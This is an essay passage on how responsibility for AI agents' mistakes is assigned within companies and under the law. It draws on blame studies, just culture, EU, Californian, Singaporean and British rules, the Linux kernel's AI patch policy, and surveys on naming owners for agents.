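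In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues gave participants stories in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. One was the main driver, and the other could intervene. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. This is roughly what Elish would predict, but only for shared mistakes.

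*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (2024), by Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, reports that participants blamed people more for an AI's mistake if those people could in theory have taken over, even if they had no time or ability to do so in practice. This matters for companies that require people to approve agents' work. If a reviewer has four minutes per change and approves a faulty one, observers may blame the reviewer for not rejecting it, without asking how long a proper check would have taken.

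In other experiments, by contrast, people blamed the machine more or the human less. In *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) studied text conversations in which an AI suggested replies. When a conversation went badly, participants assigned the AI some of the responsibility they would otherwise have assigned their human partner, so the AI was the crumple zone. In *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, Liu and Du (2022) found that people judged crashes caused by automation more harshly than similar ones caused by a human, and put more blame on the automation and its creators. In the experiment on legal decisions described earlier, participants gave the human less responsibility as the AI's role grew.

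In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) asked people about bail decisions. Participants blamed an AI and a human about equally for the same task, but were more inclined to say that the human had duties and ought to answer for the decision. Ordinary people, like philosophers, therefore distinguish between who is to blame and who should answer.

Some of the conflict probably comes from the stories. People seem to look for somebody who could have acted differently, so they blame a human with a steering wheel more than one who reads a suggested reply. The studies also asked different questions: Liu and Du compared crashes with different causes, whereas Awad and colleagues' most striking result concerns crashes in which both drivers were at fault. None of these experiments involves a colleague who has lost invoices, or someone who has to judge a person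 and then keep working with them. The results suggest that small details in an incident report, such as whether it mentions that someone could have stopped the agent, will affect whom readers blame. Predicting that observers will always blame the human, or always the AI, isn't justified by this evidence.

### Just culture and the substitution test

Industries such as aviation faced this problem long before AI agents. If an airline punishes every mistake, its staff will hide them, and if it never punishes anyone, staff may stop trusting it to deal with recklessness. *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (James Reason, 1997) recommends a *just culture*, in which people feel safe to report problems but also know which behaviour is unacceptable.

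Reason distinguished *active failures*, which are mistakes by people in direct contact with a system, from *latent conditions*, such as poor design or too few staff, which can go unnoticed for years. In the merge, the vague instruction was an active failure and the overly broad permission was a latent condition. Reason proposed a series of questions for judging the person who committed an active failure, and the last column applies them to the builder.

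| Question | What follows from the answer | The builder |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person intend both the act and the harm? | If so, it was sabotage | Intended a merge, but not this one |
| Had the person taken an unauthorised substance? | If so, it was misconduct, unless there was a good medical reason | No |
| Did the person knowingly break a safe procedure? | If so, it may have been reckless, unless the procedure was unavailable, unclear or unworkable | No procedure required a test |
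| Would a comparable colleague have done the same? | If not, it may have been negligent, unless training or selection was at fault | Unclear |
| Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? | If so, the person may need training or counselling, even if this act was blameless | None |

The fourth question is the *substitution test*, which Reason took from the human-factors specialist Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines replacing the person with someone from the same field who has similar qualifications and experience and knows only what the person knew at the time. If the replacement would probably have done the same, punishing the person achieves little, because the next person in the job is likely to make the same mistake. Investigators can also ask the person's colleagues whether they are sure they would have acted differently.

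Those colleagues usually know the outcome, which is a serious weakness. For *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to rate the care described in medical cases. Each case had two versions with the same care, but the patient suffered temporary harm in one and permanent harm in the other. The share of "appropriate" ratings was 31 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent. A colleague who knows that 310 customers lost invoices will probably judge the builder's sentence more severely than one who has seen only the sentence.

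Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, raises a more basic objection in *Just culture: who gets to draw the line?* (2009), arguing that culpability is not a fact about an act that a good enough test will uncover. Someone has to decide where acceptable behaviour ends, so it matters whether that person is a manager, a prosecutor or a colleague. This is close to Hughes's point about who may call something a mistake. A manager who approved the agent's permissions should not decide whether the builder was careless, since clearing the builder would direct attention back to the manager.

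Dekker also prefers to start by asking who has been hurt, what they need, and who has an obligation to meet that need. This is a *restorative* inquiry, whereas a *retributive* one asks which rule someone broke and what they deserve. In the merge, customers need correct accounts and the finance department needs its invoices. The builder may be obliged to help find the missing invoices, and the manager to explain to customers why nobody had checked the rule. Investigators can assign these obligations without first settling how much each person was at fault.

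### Blameless review, and the case against it

Software companies have developed their own version of these ideas, called blameless review. *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012), by John Allspaw, describes how the online marketplace Etsy does it. Engineers who contributed to an incident give a detailed account of what they did and when, and what they saw, expected and assumed, without fear of punishment. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) similarly advises reviewers to assume that people meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, and to look for contributing causes without accusing an individual or a team.

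In a blameless review of the merge, reviewers would ask why the builder's vague instruction had seemed good enough. Perhaps the agent had handled ten earlier clean-ups without trouble, the builder had only an hour, and the platform displayed a preview of account names but not of billing arrangements. Each answer gives the team something specific to fix, which telling the builder to be more careful does not. The builder is also the only person who can supply most of these answers, and is unlikely to do so if they fear dismissal.

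The obvious objection to blameless reviews is that they let everyone off, including people who really were careless. They can protect senior managers in particular, because a review can blame "the system", including the budget and the staffing, without naming who set them. Wachter and Pronovost (2009) make a careful version of this argument about hospitals in *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety*. They accept that most errors come from bad systems, but think penalties are right when, for example, doctors don't clean their hands even after the hospital has provided training and equipment.

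Defenders reply that blameless review removes punishment but keeps the obligation to explain. Allspaw says that engineers are still "on the hook" for making the company safer. In Bovens's terms, the engineer still has to give an account and answer questions, which is more than many people do after a quiet reprimand. There is some evidence that removing punishment makes people more willing to talk. After Denmark introduced a confidential, non-punitive reporting system for air traffic controllers in 2001, reports rose from 15 a year to 980, according to Nørbjerg's *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*. The increase doesn't prove that flying became safer, but people need to hear about a problem before they can fix it.

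The reply is convincing for honest mistakes but incomplete. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, so a review that always rules them out is not accountability in his full sense, though it may be useful for learning. Reason's just culture, by contrast, keeps penalties for recklessness and sabotage. The company should hold the blameless review first and use a separate process, with different people, in the rare cases where there are signs that someone knowingly took an unreasonable risk. It should also review managers' decisions, because even a blameless review can still leave the impression that the builder was the problem if it examines only what the builder did.

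It also has to match what the company says in public. An engineer who gives a frank account inside the company and then reads "user error" in its press statement will probably be less frank next time, even if the statement names nobody.

### When there are no comparable colleagues

The substitution test needs a comparable colleague, but a builder who trained as an analyst and now does all four jobs may not have one. Neither Reason nor Dekker wrote about this situation, so what follows is inference.

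The company could compare the builder with a specialist in each job. An experienced developer would probably have tried the script on a copy of the data, so the builder would fail the test. This seems unfair, because the builder never had a developer's training, and Reason's next question would also point to a fault in training or selection. Comparing the builder with another analyst who had the same agent is fairer, but the builder may then pass too easily. If no analyst would have known to try the script on a copy, every analyst would pass, whatever the damage. In both cases, the result reflects the decision to give one person all four jobs more than it reflects the builder's conduct.

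Other builders are the most natural comparison, but there may be only a few of them, each with a different background, and they may all have picked up the same bad habits. Builders have had a year or two to develop shared standards of care, which took surgeons and pilots decades. If most builders accept an agent's merge without reading the rule, passing the test shows only that a builder did what most others do.

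The test can still be useful if the company applies it to each part of the job separately. The company can ask whether another analyst would have remembered that branches of a chain pay their own bills, and judge the builder strictly on that, since it was within the builder's original field. The company can be more lenient about the builder's failure to try the change on a copy first, and ask instead whether a comparable manager would have let someone with no development experience change live accounts without a second person.

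The company could also run the substitution instead of imagining it, by giving the trial merge suggested earlier to ten people with backgrounds like the builder's. If eight accept a bad merge, the arrangement made the builder's mistake likely. If eight open the matching rule and notice the problem, the company has a reason to ask the builder why they didn't. None of the ten would know how the original merge ended, so hindsight could not distort their choices as it distorted the anaesthetists' ratings. People who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual, and the agent may not produce the same rule twice. Even so, ten attempts would be better evidence than a manager's opinion of what a reasonable builder would have done.

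## What the law settles and what it leaves to the company

A customer harmed by the account merge can claim against the wholesale company without waiting for it to decide how careless the builder was. The company may then try to recover the money from the agent's supplier or from the builder. Different rules govern each claim, so the company may have to pay the customer in full and be unable to recover any of the money.

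Suppose the merge sends the grocery chain's order for Leeds to York, and the Leeds branch loses a weekend's sales.

### Claims against the company

If the wholesale company promised to deliver to Leeds by Friday, it has broken a contract. The chain generally doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, and it makes no difference whether a person or an agent merged the accounts.

People who have no contract with the company usually have to prove negligence. Vicarious liability helps them if an employee was negligent at work, but an AI agent's mistake alone isn't enough. A claimant would have to argue that the builder carelessly typed a vague instruction, or that the company itself carelessly let agents change live accounts without a test. The second argument is often easier to make, because the claimant doesn't need to know who did what inside the company.

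The best-known ruling of this kind is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, ruled out applications after travel.

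Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the website, that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The tribunal held the company liable without needing to identify any employee who had set up or checked the chatbot.

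The ruling is weaker than its fame suggests. Business Law Today notes that it came from a tribunal rather than a court. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without producing them and gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal never had to decide whether a clear disclaimer would have protected the airline.

In June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich rejected a similar defence from a better-prepared company, Google, and held it liable for AI search summaries that had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources, but the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, Heaton (2026) reports in *You can't blame the AI*. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, describes the ruling as the latest episode in an old dispute over who answers for what appears online. Heaton also reports that Schneier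 and the data scientist Nathan Sanders think the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it.

Both rulings concern false statements, not an agent that changed or deleted something. The reasoning probably extends to actions, since there seems little reason to hold a company responsible for its software's statements but not its actions. Courts have said much less about what counts as reasonable care when an agent acts, such as how much testing a company should do before it lets an agent change live records.

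### California bars one excuse

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as Assembly Bill 316, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted".

The new section is narrow because the claimant still has to prove everything else. Defendants can argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person or company was partly at fault. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, existing law already made people responsible for injuries they caused by failing to use ordinary care. The new section doesn't replace that standard, so a company that took reasonable care can still win.

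If the merge happened in California, the wholesale company couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had chosen the matching rule. It could argue that the supplier had sold it a faulty agent, or that nobody could have expected the confusion between branches. The second argument would probably fail, because the finance department could easily have expected the confusion. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* warns companies that jurors may treat even unexpected behaviour by an AI as foreseeable, and as evidence of poor safeguards.

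The word "used" isn't limited to companies, so a builder sued personally by a customer apparently couldn't blame the agent's autonomy either. California law therefore addresses Nissenbaum's worry about the computer as scapegoat, but only in court, and an employee can still tell a manager that "the agent did it".

The problem is harder when everyone has been careful. Suppose the company tests the merge on a copy, the finance department approves the rule, and three accounts still go wrong. Someone harmed by those errors may get no compensation under negligence law. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't remove the risk that agents pose.

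The main alternative is strict liability, under which a company pays for certain harms even if it was careful. This seems fair when the company profits from the agent and the injured person had no say in its use. But it gives a careful company less credit for its precautions, and may discourage companies from using agents even where they would make fewer mistakes than people. The difference matters less for the grocery chain, which has a contract, than for a stranger. Lawmakers are also considering broader liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators from both parties are pushing to make the makers and users of advanced AI civilly and criminally liable when people misuse it.

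### Recovering the loss from the supplier

The contract between a company and its software supplier usually determines who bears the loss. Salesforce's standard agreement, for example, has long limited the supplier's total liability to roughly what the customer paid for the service in the previous twelve months, and excluded lost profits. Such terms are common in business software, although large customers can sometimes negotiate better ones.

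Suppose the wholesale company pays £50,000 a year for its platform and the merge costs it £200,000. Under a limit of twelve months' fees, it could recover at most a quarter of its loss, even if it proved the supplier was at fault. Proving fault would also be difficult, because a platform that carries out a valid instruction from an authorised account has arguably done what the supplier promised. The company that made the underlying AI model may have no contract with the wholesale company.

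Suppliers of agents outside business software also try to leave losses with customers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan does this with losses from an AI agent. Nissenbaum called this barrier to accountability "ownership without liability", and it works because the customer has agreed to it.

The main new law on suppliers is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even if nobody proves they were negligent. The IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* (2024) lists stand-alone software, software delivered over the internet and AI systems among the products the directive covers, but not open-source software developed or supplied non-commercially.

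The wholesale company can't use the directive to recover its own loss. According to the European Parliament's summary, only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. The company isn't a natural person, its customer records are professional data, and most of its loss is money. If a defective agent deleted someone's family photos, the directive would help that person, but it wouldn't help PocketOS or the finance director.

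The directive could, however, make some companies liable as manufacturers. If the builder uses an agent to write an ordering app and the company supplies the app to the public, the company may be liable for defects even if it wasn't careless. Januschewsky, who builds software with Claude Code, argues in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that small firms that make their own software should worry more about this liability than about the EU's AI Act. An internal script like the one in the merge doesn't raise the same problem, because the company never puts it on the market.

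Courts will also be able to order companies to disclose evidence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that courts must be able to require this evidence in a form people can understand, which may mean compiling an explanation instead of handing over raw files. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume that it existed or caused the harm. A company that kept no record of why its agent chose a rule could therefore have to rebut such a presumption.

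As of 5 December 2026, EU countries have four days left to bring their national laws into line with the revised Product Liability Directive. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished, twelve with draft laws, and five with no known public progress. Germany has since passed its law, which applies from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament as of 4 December, according to Januschewsky. The new rules cover products that suppliers put on the market after 8 December. Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day warns in *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that a substantial modification or update can bring one under the new rules. Suppliers update agents and platforms constantly, so this exception may matter more for them than for products that rarely change.

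The EU had also planned a separate directive on AI liability, but the European Commission withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents involving agents have revived calls for one. Members of the European Parliament disagree about bringing such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

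### Recovering the loss from the employee

If the supplier won't pay, the company may consider asking the builder to pay. Employment law makes this difficult, though how it does so varies from place to place.

English law looks the harshest on employees. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into a colleague. The employer was vicariously liable, and its insurer paid. The House of Lords then held, by three to two, that the driver had broken a duty to his employer to take care and had to reimburse it. The ruling was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct.

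An earlier English case, *Jones v Manchester Corporation* (1952), is closer to the builder's situation than *Lister*, where the employer itself had done nothing wrong. In *Jones*, a patient died after an inexperienced doctor gave an anaesthetic incorrectly, and the hospital board wanted the doctor to cover its whole loss. The Court of Appeal refused because the board had not properly supervised the doctor. It made the board bear 80% of the compensation. A company that gives an analyst an agent and a developer's work, but no reviewer, is in much the same position as the board.

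Germany limits these claims more systematically. Its labour courts decide what an employee owes by their degree of fault. For slight negligence, the employee pays nothing. For ordinary negligence, the court splits the loss based on factors such as the risk of the work, the employee's pay and whether the employer could have insured against the damage. For gross negligence, the employee usually pays in full, but a court can reduce the amount if it is far out of proportion to their wages. An employer can't make these rules stricter in the employment contract, so it couldn't hire a builder on condition that they pay for whatever their agent breaks.

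California's Labor Code requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct result of doing their job, and employees can't waive this protection. But another section makes employees liable to their employer for culpable negligence.

The last column of this table is an estimate for the merge, assuming that nobody trained the builder to test scripts.

| Legal system | Main rule | What the builder would probably pay |
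|---|---|---|
| England | The employee owes a duty of care, but the employer's own fault reduces what it can recover | A small share at most |
| Germany | The employee's share depends on how negligent they were | Nothing, or a limited share |
| California | The employer must cover losses from doing the job, though culpable negligence can make the employee liable | Probably nothing |

Employees can still lose their jobs or reputations, which weakens the objection that this protection lets them be careless with someone else's money. Few could repay £200,000 anyway. The company also chose the agent, set its permissions and kept the savings from having one person do four jobs. It can insure against the loss far more easily than the builder can. The courts are right about ordinary mistakes, and merging the jobs strengthens the case for protecting employees because more of their mistakes will fall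 outside their training.

As a result, the company usually bears most of the loss. This gives its managers a financial reason to prevent future bad merges, but it doesn't establish which person should have stopped this one.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

A few rules do concern who does what inside a company. The European Commission's *Article 26*, a page on the EU's AI Act, sets out the duties of *deployers*, the organisations that use AI systems. A deployer of a high-risk system must assign human oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. It must also keep any automatic logs from the system that it controls for at least six months.

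Article 26's requirements are close to what Romanchuk and Bondar call authority and capacity, and the same people must have both. The main omission is time. An overseer with four minutes per change might satisfy the wording if "support" means only training and software, but a court or regulator could reasonably read "support" to include enough time to do the job.

The company must find suitable people to oversee the system, but they don't need a particular job title, and Article 26 leaves companies free to organise their own resources. The duty therefore still formally applies when jobs merge. A builder can be the overseer, but only if they are competent to oversee the work. An analyst who can't judge what the agent does wouldn't qualify just because the company called them a builder.

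Article 26 doesn't generally require a second person, so a company could assign a competent builder to oversee their own agent. The AI Act makes an exception for some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where at least two people must normally verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can therefore require segregation of duties for AI when they think the risk is high enough, and they chose not to for most systems.

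Few agents on business platforms will fall under Article 26. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists covered uses such as sorting job applications, managing workers and scoring people for credit. Merging duplicate business accounts isn't on the list. The same agent would probably be covered if the builder used it to rank applicants for a warehouse job.

The duty also doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it days before that date. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design.

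One duty that already applies also covers ordinary agents. Companies must take measures to support *AI literacy*, the knowledge staff need to use AI sensibly. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that until July 2026 companies had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, whereas now they only have to support its development. The wholesale company should therefore have given the builder some training, but it doesn't have to prove that the builder could recognise a bad matching rule.

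### Functions in Singapore and in the EU's code for AI developers

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises companies to limit what agents can do before deploying them, decide which actions need human approval, test and monitor the agents, and prepare the people who use them. It also recommends dividing responsibilities among senior decision-makers, the teams that build or configure agents, security staff and users.

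The framework fits agents better than Article 26 does, because it covers low-risk business tasks and deals with permissions directly. But it assigns responsibilities mainly by function, and the builder combines some of those functions. In the merge, the builder both configured the agent's work and used the agent. The company could write down every duty in the framework and still find that the person expected to test the agent had given the instruction that needed testing. The framework's advice on human approval would help if the company required someone other than the builder to approve changes to thousands of accounts.

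The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI separates functions further, though it applies to companies that develop AI models, not those that use them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must allocate four responsibilities for the most serious risks: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company could give one person two of the responsibilities on paper, but someone who provides assurance about a risk they own is checking their own work, as is a builder who reviews their own agent's script.

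### Named senior managers in British finance

Britain's financial regulators start by identifying which person is responsible. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions, much like the officials Thompson studied. This led to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms.

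Under this regime, the regulator must approve a person before they take up certain senior functions. The firm must submit a statement of that person's responsibilities and update it when they change significantly. If the firm breaks a rule in the manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager personally, but only if it shows that they failed to take the steps someone in that position could reasonably have taken. These rules meet most of Bovens's conditions for accountability.

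In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many couldn't use their accounts for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 one of them fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had relied on the main supplier's assurances that it was ready without making sure that the bank checked them properly. The regulator didn't have to show that Abarca had written any faulty code. A manager who accepts a vendor's assurances about an AI agent might likewise be asked whether the company checked them properly.

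The regime has no separate function for AI. Responsibility for an agent falls to the manager of the area that uses it, or sometimes to the one in charge of technology, so merging the administrator's job with the developer's doesn't change who that manager is. This is the most durable of the rules described here, but it applies to someone far removed from the agent's actual mistakes. The senior manager would probably know nothing about Leeds and York, and could avoid a penalty by showing that the controls were reasonable.

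The regime also has rules for people closer to the work. A builder, like most employees of these firms, would have a personal duty to act with due skill, care and diligence. Firms that trade by algorithm must also certify each year that anyone who approves the use of a trading algorithm, whatever their title, is fit to do so. A comparable rule for agents that change customer records would have required someone at the wholesale company to ask whether the builder could judge a matching rule.

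Even rules that seem to name job titles often allow for those titles to change. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer, or anyone "performing similar functions", to certify its accounts and internal controls. None of the rules in this table depends on whether a company employs separate people as administrator, developer, analyst and architect.

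| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Attaches to | If one person does all four jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, oversight of high-risk systems | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | A function, performed by competent people | Still applies, but the builder may not be competent to oversee |
| EU AI Act, AI literacy | In force | The company, for its staff and others using AI on its behalf | Still applies, and the builder may need more training |
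| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary | Functions and teams | Duties remain, but some checks fall to the person being checked |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | In use by the AI developers that signed it | Functions | Works only if different people own the risk and assess it |
| British senior managers | In force for financial firms | A named person with an approved function | The same manager answers |

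Most of these rules don't apply to the wholesale company, because it isn't a bank or an AI developer and its merge isn't a high-risk use of AI. The grocery chain can still make the company pay for the lost weekend in Leeds, but no regulator will ask which of its managers was responsible for the agent.

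## Ways of naming who answers

The wholesale company has to decide for itself who answers for its agents, preferably before the next merge, because no regulator is likely to ask. It could choose the person who instructs an agent or the person who approves the agent's work. It could also record an owner for each agent, divide the duties by stage, put one person in charge of a whole batch or system, or hire a specialist to govern agents. Companies and software projects have tried or proposed all of these, often in combination.

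Four questions help compare them. Did the person have the authority to stop or change the merge? Could they understand it? Would they have known about it in time? Do they face consequences if it goes wrong? The questions about authority and understanding adapt Romanchuk and Bondar's definition of a responsibility vacuum, with authority here including the power to refuse. The question about consequences comes from Bovens. Timing is a separate question because the agent finished the merge within minutes, and someone who hears about it on Monday can only help repair it.

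| Who answers | Authority? | Understanding? | In time? | Consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder, who gave the instruction | Yes | The matching rule, but probably not the script | No, the agent ran the merge at once | Yes |
| A senior engineer, who approves the merge | Yes, if free to refuse | The script, but perhaps not the billing | Yes | Only if the company has said what approval means |
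| The head of sales operations, who owns the agent | Over the agent, but not over each task | The business, but not this rule | No | Yes, if the role counts in appraisals |
| Several people, each for one stage | Yes, for their stage | Yes, for their stage | Only if the agent has to stop between stages | Yes, for their stage |
| One person, for the whole batch | Yes | The rule and the error rate, but not every merge | Yes, if the agent lists the merges first | Yes |
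| A specialist, who supervises agents | Yes | Agents, but probably not the billing | Probably not | Yes |

### The person who gives the instruction

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has one of the clearest public rules of this kind. Thousands of people propose changes, called patches, and maintainers decide which to accept. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the maintainers agreed at a meeting in late 2025 that a human must be accountable for every patch, and published rules with Linux 7.0.

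Linux kernel contributors sign off each patch to certify that they have the right to submit it. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to sign off, because only a human can legally make that certification. The human submitter must also review all the AI-generated code and take "full responsibility for the contribution". When an AI assistant finds and fixes a bug, it must report anything it couldn't build or test and never send the result to the maintainers itself.

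An earlier version of the documentation also asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the agent and the model, but the current rules no longer mention it. In July 2026 Brauner (2026) proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models gave software companies free advertising and maintainers little information. Another developer, Jeff Layton, then proposed dropping the tag because many people didn't use it and nobody had a clear purpose for the information. Pinchart (2026) pointed out in reply that another kernel document still asked contributors to disclose such tools. By October, only about 10% of 18,533 recent changes carried the tag, although developers believed that AI use was much more widespread, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026).

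In the developers' discussion, some maintainers said the information helped them decide how to review a patch and how urgently. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes a report that maintainers still want it, but in the cover letter that accompanies a patch instead of the permanent record. LPAR objects that it will then be hard to tell whether AI introduced a defect.

The objection about causal attribution is fair, but the sign-off still identifies the person who submitted the patch. Kubernetes, another large open-source project, similarly requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids them to list an AI as co-author, according to its policy as quoted in a message to the kernel's mailing list.

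The kernel's experience suggests that companies should be careful about relying on disclosure. Maintainers can refuse a patch without a sign-off, but they can't tell that an AI disclosure tag is missing unless they know AI was involved. A company that asks staff to report their use of agents will have the same problem unless its platform records agents separately.

Making the person who instructs an agent answer for its mistakes requires no new job or register. This approach suits the Linux kernel particularly well because most contributors can read code, and a patch has no effect until a maintainer accepts it. The maintainers are also a forum in Bovens's sense, because they can question contributors and reject their work. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, opposes banning AI tools and argues that developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use.

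The builder in the merge is in a worse position. They had the authority to stop the agent and would face consequences, but the agent wrote the rule and ran the script without a pause, so the builder had no chance to intervene. The wholesale company could copy the kernel's ban on agents sending anything themselves by having the agent prepare the merge and requiring the builder to start it. The builder would then have a chance to stop the merge, but a builder who trained as an analyst still might not understand the script.

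### The person who approves

Companies may respond to an incident by requiring a second person to review changes, as Amazon's cloud business did after an outage in December 2025. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* recommends senior review of any AI-assisted change that could affect revenue, legal compliance or customers.

A rule based on seniority assumes that the most experienced engineer is the best person to find the mistake. The mistake in the merge was about billing. A senior engineer would probably have insisted on a test, but could have read the results without realising that Leeds and York pay separately. Someone from finance with no technical training might have noticed within minutes. The company should therefore choose approvers more for their knowledge of the likely damage than for their rank.

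The main drawback is the time it takes the approver, and approval becomes a formality if there are too many changes. Even when the approver has plenty of time, adding a second person can weaken responsibility, because the builder and the approver may each rely on the other to check the rule.

The company can reduce this risk by asking approvers to state what they checked. "Approved" leaves that unclear, whereas "I checked the matching rule against our billing arrangements" describes a duty that one person accepted. An approver who can't truthfully write that sentence has a reason to refuse. The approver should also write the statement personally, because some of the approvals at Bashi AI came from agents using people's accounts.

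### A named owner for each agent

A named owner is a person the company has listed in advance as answerable for a particular agent. Microsoft's sponsors, described earlier, are an example. The scheme is easy to start because it requires only a list of agents with a name beside each, but somebody has to update the list when people change jobs or the company stops using an agent.

The owner in the merge was the head of sales operations, who could have restricted the agent's permissions or switched it off. But nobody asked them about the merge, and they would have heard about it only after invoices went missing. They can reasonably answer for letting the agent change live accounts without a test, but not in the same way for the matching rule, because it didn't exist until the builder typed the instruction.

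Ownership works best for an agent with one steady job. If an agent only answers customers' questions about deliveries, its owner can read its conversations, learn where it goes wrong and correct it. But a builder's agent does whatever its users ask, so if 200 employees use it, its owner answers for instructions from all of them, including people the owner has never met.

For agents of this kind, it may be better to name an owner for each powerful *permission*. One person could own the permission to change live customer accounts, whichever agent or employee uses it, and could require them to ask before changing more than 100 accounts. This is more work than keeping a list of agents, but the owner could have stopped the merge.

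### How many companies name an owner

In February and March 2026, Ivanti (2026), which sells IT management software, surveyed 3,900 people in six countries, including 1,500 IT professionals. Help Net Security's *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations* reports that 85% of the IT professionals said every AI agent and workflow in their IT organisation had a named, accountable owner. Only 42% said accountability held up in practice. So at least about half of those who reported named owners did not say that accountability held up.

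The Cloud Security Alliance, a trade body, surveyed 445 IT and security professionals in September and November 2025 for *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*. Only 15% said that more than three-quarters of their organisation's agents had defined ownership. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

The surveys' different questions probably explain more of the gap between their results, though companies may also have named many owners between the two. Ivanti's figure covers agents inside the IT organisation, where somebody has usually installed them officially. The Cloud Security Alliance's figure covers the whole organisation, and more than half of its respondents reported agents that nobody had authorised. People also can't name an owner for an agent they haven't found. In a Cloud Security Alliance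 (2026) survey paid for by Token Security, another seller of agent security, 82% of organisations had unknown agents running on their systems. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, so some agents on an official list may belong to people who left long ago.

Many companies seem to have given the job to departments, which are harder for the finance director to question than a person. Strata Identity reports that, in a survey it commissioned, responsibility for agents' identities lay with security teams at 39% of organisations, IT departments at 32% and specialised AI security teams at 13%.

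Naming someone also helps little if the company can't tell what the agent did. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) describes another Cloud Security Alliance survey, of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Several teams shared responsibility for how agents log in and what they can reach, and some organisations couldn't identify an owner. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's announcement, 68% couldn't clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. Aembit, which sells access controls for agents, commissioned the survey.

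Every company that paid for these surveys sells something customers are more likely to buy if they worry about agents, so the low figures may exaggerate the problem. The 85% may be too high, because the IT professionals were describing their own departments. The surveys support the modest conclusion that many companies have recorded owners for some agents, but far fewer have made ownership work for all of them.

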